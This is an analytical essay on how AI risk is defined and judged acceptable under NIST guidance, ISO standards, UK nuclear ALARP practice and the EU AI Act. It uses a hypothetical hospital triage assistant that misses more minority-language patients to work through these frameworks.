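A large hospital may have hundreds of risks, too many for its board to discuss. Departments therefore keep risk registers, which typically list each risk's likelihood, consequences, planned response and owner. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) explains how an organisation can combine these registers. Staff merge the registers for individual technologies into one technology register, then add its main entries to an enterprise risk register alongside other risks, such as fire or a shortage of nurses. From this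 they prepare a short enterprise risk profile for the organisation's leaders.

NIST, which published that guide, released a draft revision in October 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), and is taking comments until 7 December. The announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), lists six disciplines that the guide covers, including cybersecurity, privacy and "super intelligence". NIST wants organisations to describe technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide money between them. The draft keeps the idea of using technology registers to build the enterprise profile. NIST therefore recommends an enterprise view of AI in this draft while maintaining the harm-centred AI RMF.

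Part of the hospital's register might look like this, with invented figures.

| Risk | Financial estimate for a year | Expected effect on the budget | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack closes the patient records for a week | 5% chance of losing $20 million | $1 million loss | 0.5 |
| The server room overheats | 10% chance of losing $3 million | $300,000 loss | 0 |
| The assistant misses 14% of minority-language patients instead of 4% | 5% chance of a $2 million payment for each extra death | $200,000 loss | 2 |
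| The assistant frees more beds than planned | 30% chance of gaining $1 million | $300,000 gain | 0 |

The language gap ranks last of the three threats by expected loss but first by deaths. If the board asked to see only threats with an expected loss above $250,000, it would never hear about the gap. A hospital therefore needs the mission column, and NIST is right to ask for more than a financial estimate. The effect on reputation is harder to estimate because it depends largely on whether a journalist finds out.

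Staff can also lose information when they combine the registers. The emergency department might record a miss rate of 14% for one group of patients. The technology department, which has 40 systems to report on, might give only the overall rate: "triage assistant: 5% miss rate, within contract". Both entries are accurate, but only the first would give the board a reason to ask questions. ISO/IEC advise organisations to pass problems and lessons from individual AI projects up to higher levels, but this would help only if someone at project level had recognised the gap between the two rates as a problem.

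### The hospital's ledger

The hospital finds that it could close the language gap for $800,000 a year by hiring night interpreters and paying the vendor to retrain the assistant. The miss rate for minority-language patients would fall from 14% to 4%, preventing 20 misses and two deaths a year. The expected reduction in payments to families would be

2 × 5% × $2 million = $200,000.

The hospital would therefore spend $800,000 to avoid $200,000 in claims, and a manager who considered only money would reject the proposal. The net cost of $600,000 comes to $300,000 for each death prevented, which is far below the value that US government agencies usually place on preventing a death.

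The result depends on how often families receive compensation. The proposal would break even if 20% of deaths led to a payment, or if the average payment were $8 million. Suppose instead that families who speak a minority language find it harder to bring a claim, and only 2.5% of the deaths in these families lead to a payment. The expected saving would then fall to $100,000, although just as many patients would die. The financial calculation gives the least weight to patients whose families are least able to sue, who may also be the patients the assistant serves badly.

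It also matters what the manager compares the proposal with.

| | Nurses alone | Assistant | Assistant with the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Deaths | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Saving, after the cost of closing the gap | $0 | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |
| Expected payments to families | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Saving minus payments | –$1.2 million | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |

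Closing the gap leaves the hospital $600,000 worse off than keeping the assistant as it stands. But if the hospital had considered both parts together before it bought the assistant, it would have compared the whole package with nurses alone. The package saves four lives, leaves the hospital $2.6 million better off and reduces misses in both language groups. It looks unattractive only because the hospital already has the $3 million and treats the interpreters as a new expense.

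### Patient safety as an objective

A defender of ISO 31000 would object that organisations don't have to judge risk in purely financial terms. ISO says that the case for treating a risk is "broader than solely economic considerations" and should reflect an organisation's obligations, voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views. The hospital can make patient safety an objective and set a separate criterion for it, such as a miss rate of at most 6% in every language group, the rate the nurses achieved. The assistant fails this test at 14%, so the hospital would have to treat the risk. Its accountants would then look for the cheapest way to meet the limit instead of asking whether a death costs the hospital enough to justify preventing it.

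This is a good answer to the claim that the enterprise conception can only account for money, but a weaker one to the question of who protects the patients, because the hospital decides whether to adopt the limit. ISO/IEC assign the choice of objectives and overall appetite for risk to the governing body, and leave management to identify, assess and treat the risks. Patients can give their views, and ISO wants organisations to consider them, but patients do not make the decision. A board that heard their views and then did not set a limit for each language group could still claim to have followed the guidelines.

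Conflicts between objectives are harder to resolve. Suppose the board adopts the 6% limit and also promises to break even, but the hospital has no spare $800,000. ISO wants senior leaders to state how they deal with conflicting objectives but gives no rule for resolving them. Under a policy that puts patient safety first, managers will have to cut something else, while a policy of balancing safety and cost gives them very little guidance.

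The hospital could also reconsider its objectives. If the board raised the limit from 6% to 15%, the assistant would pass and the register would no longer show a breach, but every patient would face the same danger as before. A board may have honest reasons to change an objective, such as learning that no hospital can meet it. An outsider therefore needs to know when and why the board changed the limit, as well as whether the assistant now meets it.

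Outside rules can narrow the board's choices. The hospital should take medical negligence law, its regulator's licence and laws against discrimination into account when it sets its criteria. Where such rules are strong, the enterprise conception can work well because it gives managers a way to organise compliance. A company that sells an AI companion in a country with few rules for such products has much more freedom to choose objectives that its product already meets.

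### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI clause by clause, and in many places it states only that the general guidance applies. Its additions often concern effects outside the organisation. It warns that an AI system may affect more people than its owner first expected, including people in other parts of society, and advises organisations to watch for effects on fairness, privacy, employment and human rights. It also recommends that each organisation keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI.

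Some of the additions suit the hospital's problem. When an AI system replaces an existing one, ISO/IEC suggest comparing the two, including any "risk transfers". The assistant has transferred risk in this sense from majority-language to minority-language patients. ISO/IEC also mention that staff may lose skills as they come to rely on AI. The hospital could enter this in its register as a threat to its ability to work without the assistant, and it would not first have to say when declining skill becomes a hazard.

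European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes in February 2024, although critics in Europe object to basing standards under the AI Act on an organisation's objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the standard requires a risk assessment and, for systems with a high potential impact on individuals, groups or society, an AI system impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed guidance on the impact assessment.

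The impact assessment partly corrects the financial view of risk because it begins with the people affected. The hospital would have to consider the extra deaths among minority-language patients even if no family made a claim. But ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and, as Dhiman points out, leaves it to context, contracts or the law to determine which risks are unacceptable. A certificate would show that the hospital had a procedure for assessing its effect on patients, but not whether the assistant's miss rate was 4% or 14%.

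### Auditors and lawmakers

Procedures are easier to audit than outcomes, which has long worried critics of enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, published *The Risk Management of Nothing* in 2009, after banks with elaborate risk systems had suffered enormous losses. He argued that companies had built their risk systems around controls and documents that auditors could check. He also argued that they treated their appetite for risk as a fixed quantity and paid too little attention to dangers arising from connections between firms.

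Both problems could occur with the triage assistant. The hospital might review its register every three months, record an owner for each risk and pass every audit while the 14% miss rate stayed the same. It would also have little reason to consider homogenization, because a mistake shared by every hospital in the region lies outside any one hospital's objectives.

Lawmakers have nevertheless borrowed from corporate practice. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski identified enterprise risk management as one of several models behind AI law, along with others such as cost-benefit analysis by regulators. Laws that use the enterprise model give companies much of the job of finding and reducing the harm their own systems may do to others. Kaminski also argued that risk regulation tends to assume that people will use a technology and then tries to make it less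 harmful. It offers little to people who want compensation for harm they have already suffered, or who think nobody should use the technology at all.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies this job, because they know their systems better than a regulator does. Fines can also bring a company's interests closer to the public's. If the hospital faced a 30% chance each year of a $2 million fine for leaving the language gap open, closing it would avoid $600,000 in expected fines and $200,000 in claims, which would cover the $800,000 cost. But the hospital would have the same financial incentive to reduce its chance of being caught, for example by no longer recording patients' languages.

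### Benefits, budgets and responsibility

Despite these weaknesses, managers using ISO 31000 have to consider losses that other assessors can easily overlook. If the hospital switches the assistant off for six months while the vendor retrains it, the hospital loses $1.5 million in savings, and the nurses miss ten more patients than the assistant would have, leading to one more death on average. The nurses miss eight fewer minority-language patients but 18 more majority-language patients. Someone who assessed only the assistant's hazards might record the pause as a pure gain in safety, but under ISO 31000 the benefits the hospital gives up are also effects on its objectives.

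Quinn and colleagues criticise ordinary technology risk management for neglecting such positive risks, and they provide separate types of response for threats and opportunities. The hospital could use the same approach to decide whether to extend the assistant to other patients or departments. A confident forecast of savings can outweigh a poorly measured harm, so the hospital should apply the same standard of evidence to both.

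Money spent on one risk is not available for another. If $800,000 spent on extra cardiac nurses would prevent three deaths a year, the hospital would save more lives by hiring them than by closing the language gap. It might still choose to close the gap, because its own software created the inequality and the law may require it to act. Neither a list of harms nor a hazard analysis of the assistant would have included the option of hiring cardiac nurses.

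The enterprise conception also makes it harder for senior managers to leave AI to the technical staff. ISO holds top management accountable for managing risk and advises organisations to name a risk owner with the authority to act. A treatment plan should state who approves it, what resources it needs and when the work will be finished. An engineer may discover that the assistant misreads "heavy" and that the hospital's procedure prevents nurses from correcting it. The engineer probably cannot rewrite the procedure or spend $800,000 on interpreters and retraining, but the chief executive can.

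## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The hospital's chief executive can approve $800,000 a year for interpreters and retraining, but someone has to decide whether a miss rate of 14% is high enough to require the spending. Guide 51 treats a risk as tolerable if people accept it in a given context on the basis of society's current values, and safety regulators have turned that idea into fixed limits and tests of cost. ISO 31000 leaves the criteria to the organisation. NIST tells organisations to use their sector's criteria or, if there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

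### Upper and lower limits

British nuclear regulation is a well-developed example of fixed limits. In 1987 Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the UK government, describes the scheme that followed. A risk above an upper level is unacceptable. A risk below a lower level is "broadly acceptable", and regulators do not press for further reductions. A risk between the two levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

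The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls these levels the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective, and sets both for each of nine targets. Its levels for normal operation are as follows, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose.

| Person exposed | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with radiation | 20 mSv a year (1 in 1,000) | 1 mSv a year (1 in 20,000) |
| Member of the public | 1 mSv a year (1 in 20,000) | 0.02 mSv a year (1 in a million) |

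The figures in brackets are the chance that a year's dose eventually causes a fatal cancer, if each millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points. ONR derived the public's lower level from the same assumption. HSE had proposed that a 1 in a million risk of death per year was broadly acceptable, and

(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/20,000 per mSv) = 0.02 mSv.

Both upper levels in the table are legal limits. If a plant exceeds an upper level, ONR considers shutting it down. An operator who reaches the lower level must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, but ONR will not spend time looking for one.

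Nobody has set such limits for hospital triage. According to the original explanation of the scheme, in the edition on ONR's website, the nuclear limits do not apply unchanged to every other risk. Suppose a health authority borrowed the general upper limit for the public in HSE's 2001 guidance, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Suppose also that each patient visits once a year and that minority-language speakers make up a tenth of all patients, the same share as among time-critical patients.

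| Deaths from misses per 10,000 patients | Nurses alone | Assistant | Assistant with the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minority-language | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| All | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The nurses exceed the limit in both groups. The assistant is exactly at the limit on average, but far above it for minority-language patients. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous sites, would prevent the authority from relying on the average, because inspectors assess individual risk for "hypothetical people at greatest risk". At the hospital, those people speak a minority language and probably arrive at night.

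A fixed limit protects this patient well because no benefit to the majority can compensate for exceeding it. But the number is hard to justify outside the industry it came from. People who live near a reactor are usually healthy, whereas a patient with a stroke is already in danger. If the authority counted only time-critical patients, the assistant's average would be 50 deaths per 10,000, and every option in the table would far exceed the limit.

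Limits can also become stricter without new evidence of danger. ONR lowered its dose targets in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that operators and regulators treat the lower levels as targets, even though the lower level for the public is less than a hundredth of the dose an average person in the UK receives each year and about a quarter of the dose a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight.

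In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed that 0.02 mSv was too cautious and promised an expert panel on how the industry applies the scheme, but left the legal dose limits unchanged. At the end of September, Wangmo reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) that some clarifications, including those on risk definitions, were more than 90 days overdue. ONR's draft of new assessment principles (2026) replaces numerical targets with "risk indicators" and the Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the government's reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks.

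The taskforce wants ministers to define what is tolerable, because this depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. This is a good reason, since an engineer can estimate a dose but has no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. People who live near a plant have some say, but no veto. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), anyone could comment on the draft between 27 July and 18 September 2026.

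### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two levels, the decision depends on cost. British case law has generally required an operator to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, people in the nuclear industry interpret this as a multiplier. At the upper level, an operator can reject a measure only if it costs ten times the value of its benefit. At the lower level, the multiplier is one.

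To apply the test, the hospital needs a value for preventing a death. HSE's 2001 guidance used about £1 million, then worth roughly $1.4 million. The US Department of Transportation, which regulates road and air safety, used $13.2 million for analyses in 2023 prices. Economists derive these figures from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, or the extra wages they demand for small increases, so the figures are not the price of a particular person's life.

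Closing the language gap costs $800,000 a year and prevents two deaths, or $400,000 per death prevented. The next table gives the highest annual cost at which the hospital would still have to act.

| Value of preventing one death | Limit for two deaths, factor of 1 | Limit for two deaths, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, $1.4 million | $2.8 million | $28 million |
| US Department of Transportation, $13.2 million | $26.4 million | $264 million |

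The actual cost is below all four limits, so the practicability test requires the fix even with the lower value and no extra weight for safety. The fix did not look worthwhile in the hospital's ledger because the ledger counted only the $200,000 in payments to families. Under ALARP, the benefit is the life saved, whether or not the patient's relatives are likely to sue.

Gross disproportion matters when a fix is expensive. If closing the gap cost $40 million a year, or $20 million per death, the fix would fail a simple comparison with the American value. With a factor of ten, the hospital would still have to pay for it. Lawyers disagree about whether the law gives safety this extra weight. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011, and that one of the judges, Lord Mance, called it "an unjustified gloss on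 the statutory wording". The taskforce proposed a test of what is proportionate instead, but the UK government said it would keep the phrase "grossly disproportionate" and define it in legislation. Leaving the triage assistant's language gap open would fail either test.

The hospital's duty would continue after it had closed the gap. Suppose a second assessment of everyone in the ordinary queue cost $3 million a year and caught half of the remaining 80 misses. It would prevent four deaths at $750,000 each, so the hospital would have to provide it too. The duty also grows as technology improves. If a better translation program halved the cost of a safety measure, the hospital might have to adopt something it had reasonably rejected the year before. The rule suits AI well because regulators don't have to rewrite it for each new product.

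A series of measures can exhaust a budget even if each one is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce criticises the nuclear industry for reducing risks one at a time while nobody is responsible for the balance across the whole system. A hospital that spent $3.8 million on triage might have to dismiss cardiac nurses who would have saved more patients.

HSE's inspectors do consider one kind of side effect: if a measure transfers risk to other people, they weigh the added risk against the measure's benefits. The assistant causes 16 extra misses among minority-language patients but avoids 36 among the majority, a net reduction of 20. ALARP would therefore not necessarily prevent the hospital from using the assistant, but it would require the hospital to close the gap, because doing so is so cheap.

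The operator first judges how much risk is acceptable. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* makes the "dutyholder", the organisation with the legal duty, responsible for managing risk, and a regulator then checks its reasoning. The calculation would count the patient deaths prevented, but neither the operator nor the regulator would have to ask patients what they thought was reasonable.

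### At least as good as before

Under a rule used by French transport engineers, a new railway or metro system must be at least as good overall (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) as a comparable existing one. The rule appears in the European railway standard EN 50126 as GAMAB, and engineers can apply it without setting a risk limit or putting a value on a life. Some developers of general-purpose AI models make a related comparison when they estimate "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow.

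| Missed patients a year | Nurses alone | Assistant | At least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language | 108 | 72 | Yes |
| Minority-language | 12 | 28 | No |
| All | 120 | 100 | Yes |

The word "globally" means that a system may be worse in one respect if it is at least as good overall, so the assistant passes. This is often reasonable for a metro, because the same passengers benefit from better brakes and suffer from slower evacuation. At the hospital, one group benefits and another loses. A rule applied to each group separately would reject the assistant unless the hospital closed the gap or left minority-language patients to the nurses.

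The evidence for the failure is also stronger than the evidence for the pass. Suppose the figures came from one year with the nurses and one with the assistant. If the two were equally good, the assistant would have at least 20 fewer misses overall by chance in about one comparison in 12. It would have at least 16 more misses among the minority-language patients in fewer than one in 200. A hospital that required strong evidence for both results would therefore find that the assistant was worse for the minority before finding that it was better overall.

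The comparison depends heavily on the old system. Once the assistant has replaced the nurses, its successor might have to beat only 28 minority-language misses instead of 12. The rule also gives the hospital no reason to spend $800,000 on an assistant that has already passed, and it is of little use for a product with no obvious predecessor, such as a companionship chatbot. The rule is appealing because people have already lived with the old level of risk, but they may have tolerated it without consenting to it, and minority-language patients never agreed to accept a higher miss rate.

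### An organisation's own tolerance

A company can also base its limit on how much risk it is willing or able to bear. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Risk capacity is how much an organisation could lose before it was in serious trouble.

Suppose the hospital has $5 million in reserve for claims, and each payment to a family is $2 million. The reserve would run out only if the hospital had to make three or more payments in a year, which has a probability of about 1.4%. The board might well accept that risk. Doubling the reserve would let the hospital cover five payments instead of two, but it wouldn't make any patient safer. Capacity is therefore a sensible limit on a hospital's financial risk but a poor one on risk to its patients.

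NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It says that the acceptable level depends heavily on context and may change over time, and that owners, industries, communities and policymakers can all influence it. This is reasonable for a voluntary framework that covers both spam filters and triage software, since no single number could suit both. The dispute over nuclear targets also shows what can happen when people apply a number too rigidly. The drawback is that two hospitals could follow the AI RMF equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same 14%.

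NIST says that if an AI system poses an unacceptable risk, organisations should safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage its risks well enough. It gives examples of unacceptable risk, such as when serious damage is about to happen, severe harm is already occurring or there is a risk of catastrophe, but mostly leaves organisations to judge when a risk is unacceptable.

The examples are hard to apply literally, however. About ten patients die each year because the assistant misses them, so severe harm is already occurring. If the hospital switched the assistant off for that reason, the nurses would miss 120 patients and about 12 would die. The instruction works better if the managers count only harm beyond what would happen without the system, separately for each group. They would then stop using the assistant for minority-language patients and keep it for everyone else.

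NIST wants the provider of a system to document its residual risk, partly to inform end users about the possible effects. At the hospital, the end users are nurses. NIST acknowledges that "affected individuals", such as the woman with the stroke, bear the residual risk directly, but she might never see the document. Even if she did, reading it would not give her a say in how much risk is acceptable.

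### Rights and probabilities

All these rules are easier to apply to deaths than to rights. The European Union's AI Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but it defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. This seems to imply that a serious interference with a right could be acceptable if it were unlikely enough.

The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave (2022) doubt that rights can be measured in this way. Gasiola and colleagues summarise their position as treating fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. These boundaries stay the same however unlikely a violation is. The doubt is most convincing when the interference is deliberate. If the police identify everyone at a lawful demonstration, the loss of anonymity is certain, so it would be odd to defend the plan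 by citing a probability. The doubt is less convincing for accidental harm. Almost any hospital procedure has some chance of treating a patient unfairly, and if every such chance were banned, the hospital could not operate.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that European law already balances rights against other interests, and that the AI Act does so in two steps. Lawmakers or assessors first weigh the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical purposes. In the second step, they weigh the reduction in risk that a rule would bring against the burden on companies and regulators. Depending on the result, the law prohibits a system, imposes requirements on it or leaves it alone.

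This balancing needs a measure of severity, and money is often unsuitable. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, but nobody can convincingly put a price on the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences by seriousness, partly by looking at which rights courts have preferred in earlier cases. Ranks avoid false precision, but they can't show how many minor interferences are as bad as one grave one. The proposed balancing also uses expected risk, which multiplies severity by probability, so assessors would still have to give the ranks numerical values.

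Multiplying probability by severity can also hide rare but severe harms. Suppose program A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm with a severity of 90 out of 100, and program B has a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm with a severity of 5. Their expected risks are 0.09 and 0.5. A regulator who examined only programs above 0.3 would examine B and ignore A, even if A could put an innocent person in prison. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk.

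They argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach instead. An assessor first decides how serious the interference would be, and considers probability only if it is serious enough. With a severity threshold of 50, the regulator would examine A and ignore B. A very low probability might still move a system to a less strict category, such as from prohibited to high-risk. Someone who regards rights as absolute boundaries would reject this reclassification, but without it the law would have to treat a remote possibility the same as a daily practice.

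Severity-first assessment seems right for the triage assistant. A missed stroke can kill, and a higher miss rate for one language group may be discrimination, so the vendor could not avoid scrutiny by saying that the assistant fails only 0.1% of all arriving patients. The hospital would also struggle to justify the interference when it could remove the gap for $800,000. The approach is weaker for small harms that accumulate. If program B were a social media feed that slightly worsened the mental health of millions, a regulator who filtered by severity might never count that harm.

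### When the provider chooses the method

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's categories with the regions of the British scheme. Prohibited systems correspond to intolerable risks, and high-risk systems to risks that are tolerable only if the provider reduces them far enough. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because a nuclear plant's region depends on its estimated risk, whereas an AI system's category depends mainly on what people use it for. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, for example, however accurate the software is.

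Providers of high-risk systems must reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but as Teichmann points out, the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy. Developers, standards bodies and regulators have to set them, and a draft European standard already proposes criteria for acceptability. A provider may argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice, which would exempt the system from the high-risk requirements.

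This much freedom lets a provider engage in the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about, by choosing either a flattering definition of the event or a flattering way to treat uncertainty. If the hospital observed 28 misses among 200 minority-language patients, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 9.9% to 19.5%. A vendor who used the lower end could claim to meet a 10% limit, while a cautious regulator who used the upper end would find a rate nearly twice the limit.

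A severity-first rule blocks some of this, because a provider cannot use a small probability to avoid the first step. But it also gives the provider a reason to understate severity, perhaps by recording the harm as "delayed treatment" when the delay can be fatal. Even if the vendor had to report estimates under several interpretations, it could still argue afterwards for the most favourable one. It would be safer for someone else to set the event, the patient groups, the severity scale and the confidence limit before the tests begin. A regulator could do this with a panel that included minority-language patients, who would then have a say before the hospital stood to lose $3 million a year.

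## Europe's choice of a risk definition for AI standards

Unless the law defines what counts as a risk, a regulator cannot fix the event, the patient groups and the severity scale before a vendor tests its software. The European Union had to choose a definition for the AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products but also protects people's rights. By the time the Act became law in 2024, ISO and IEC had published two AI standards built around an organisation's objectives. The EU chose the product-safety definition instead, and European standards bodies have since been working out how to apply it to rights.

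### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Guide 51 does. In *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, a European Commission presentation from May 2024, Tatjana Evas explained that this definition matches the EU's other product laws and contrasted it with definitions based on the effect of uncertainty.

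Those other product laws include the rules for machinery, toys and medical devices. In each, lawmakers set the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and products that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The definition of risk in such a standard therefore has legal consequences. If the standard defined risk in terms of a company's objectives, the maker of the triage assistant might gain that presumption without examining what happens to patients.

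The definition of risk is incomplete because the Act does not say what harm is. Evas's presentation gave the usual meaning in product law, "injury or damage". That covers a child choking on a toy, but it may not cover a stranger reading someone's private records.

Article 9 of the Act is more specific about what providers must do. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and choose measures to address them in the same order of preference as Guide 51, starting with safer design. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, so the vendor could not measure a 14% miss rate and then set a limit of 15%.

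### Why the international standards did not fit

The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared the Act with the standards that ISO and IEC had written or planned. Its first, fairly favourable assessment, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that international standards already covered some of the requirements and that European committees planned to fill many of the remaining gaps.

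The JRC was more critical after the Act passed. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act requires standards that address risks to individuals. The JRC saw "fundamental differences" between the two tasks.

For example, suppose the vendor's contract leaves the hospital to pay all claims. The 2.8 deaths a year among minority-language patients would then cost the vendor nothing directly, and an assessment based on its sales and profits might leave them out. A defender of ISO 31000 would point out that the vendor could make patient safety one of its objectives, but the AI Act requires it to count the deaths either way.

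The definition of risk was one of several obstacles. At the May 2024 event, Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC also objected that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 focused on organisations instead of products, offered more guidance than requirements and left technical gaps. The JRC holds that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it could not have supported one even if it had used Guide 51's definition of risk.

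JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, had to fill the gap. By September 2024 it had declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee set up three groups to study terminology, the acceptability of risk, and how the new standard would fit with existing risk frameworks.

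### From hazard to overall residual risk

CEN-CENELEC published the resulting draft, prEN 18228, for comment in May as *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft is based on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management", and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

The standard's scope narrowed during drafting. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described a standard for risks with potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May version refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank would therefore need another standard to address the risk of its software losing money on bad loans.

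The draft is mainly for providers, so the vendor would do most of the work and the hospital would supply information. The main steps for the triage assistant might look like this.

| Step in the draft | What the vendor could do |
|---|---|
| Establish criteria for acceptable risk | Limit misses to 6% in every language group |
| Consider the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Plan for nurses who accept every ranking on a busy night |
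| Identify hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations | Record that a patient with a stroke may call a weak arm "heavy" |
| Estimate and evaluate each risk | Compare the 14% miss rate with the limit |
| Control the risks in order of preference | Retrain the assistant first, then add an alert, then warn the nurses |
| Evaluate the residual risks, then the overall residual risk | Check each remaining cause of misses, then all of them together |
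| Collect and review information after sale | Ask hospitals for later diagnoses, broken down by language |

The overall evaluation matters because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the vendor decides that no single cause may lead to misses in more than 3% of time-critical minority-language patients, and that all causes together may lead to misses in no more than 6%. After retraining, translation errors, unusual descriptions of symptoms and incomplete records each cause 5 misses a year among 200 such patients. Each cause passes at 2.5%, but together they affect 15 patients, or 7.5%, so the assistant fails.

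The vendor chose both limits in this example. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable in a standard that has to cover hiring software as well as triage. The JRC had accepted that standards might not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every system, and wanted clear rules for choosing them instead.

The draft limits the vendor's freedom in two ways. First, it requires objectivity and includes an annex on evidence. Hospital records showing that nurses missed 6% of each group would be good evidence for a 6% limit. Second, it requires the vendor to take into account the state of the art, meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice. If most competing products missed 5% of patients in every language group, the vendor would struggle to defend 14%. But if every product on the market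 served minority-language patients badly, comparing them would put little pressure on any vendor to do better.

Patients could also influence the criteria. The draft's definitions, which the standards shop iTeh reproduces in *AI Risk Management*, describe consultation as useful when a provider sets criteria or evaluates risks. They also cover "proxies", such as advocacy groups and ombudspersons, who represent people likely to be affected. A patients' association could therefore argue for a separate limit for each language group before the vendor had results to defend.

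### When interference with a right is a harm

JTC 21 filled the gap in the Act by rewriting Guide 51's definition of harm. Its draft defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these harms.

The definition is thus broader than Guide 51's in one respect and narrower in another. It covers the creditworthy applicants whom the bank refused, if the refusals amount to discrimination. It would not cover an AI system that let a factory poison a remote lake, unless the pollution could affect somebody's health or rights. This is odd, because the Act's stated purpose includes environmental protection. The draft also repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property or the environment. A provider could therefore face a kind of serious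 incident that it had no reason to consider in its risk assessment.

The new term, interference, means an impairment of the protection that a right provides, even if it causes no loss. Reading another person's private information without consent interferes with the right to privacy even if nothing else happens. The victim does not have to know about it, as in the draft's example of covert surveillance. Police who use software to identify everyone at a lawful demonstration would be causing harm in this sense, even though nobody is injured and the software works perfectly.

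For the hospital, the choice of harm changes the probability enormously.

| What counts as harm | Time-critical minority-language patients harmed in a year | Probability for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Death because of a miss | 2.8 of 200 | 1.4% |
| A missed condition | 28 of 200 | 14% |
| Triage by a system that works less well for the patient's language group | 200 of 200 | 100% |

In the last row, even a patient whom the assistant ranks correctly receives a less reliable service than a majority-language patient. If that alone is an interference, it is certain to occur, and the assessment depends on how severe it is and whether the law permits it. The patients have a good claim to special attention because the draft defines a vulnerable group partly by the protected characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include language. But a court might decide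 that only the missed patients, or none of the patients, suffered unlawful discrimination. The draft allows providers to consider how affected people see the matter without treating their view as decisive.

### Whether a method for devices can handle rights

Engineers developed hazard analysis for products whose failures they could usually recognise without legal advice, such as an infusion pump delivering ten times the correct dose. But when the harm is to someone's rights, what counts as harm is a legal question, and a court ruling can change the answer.

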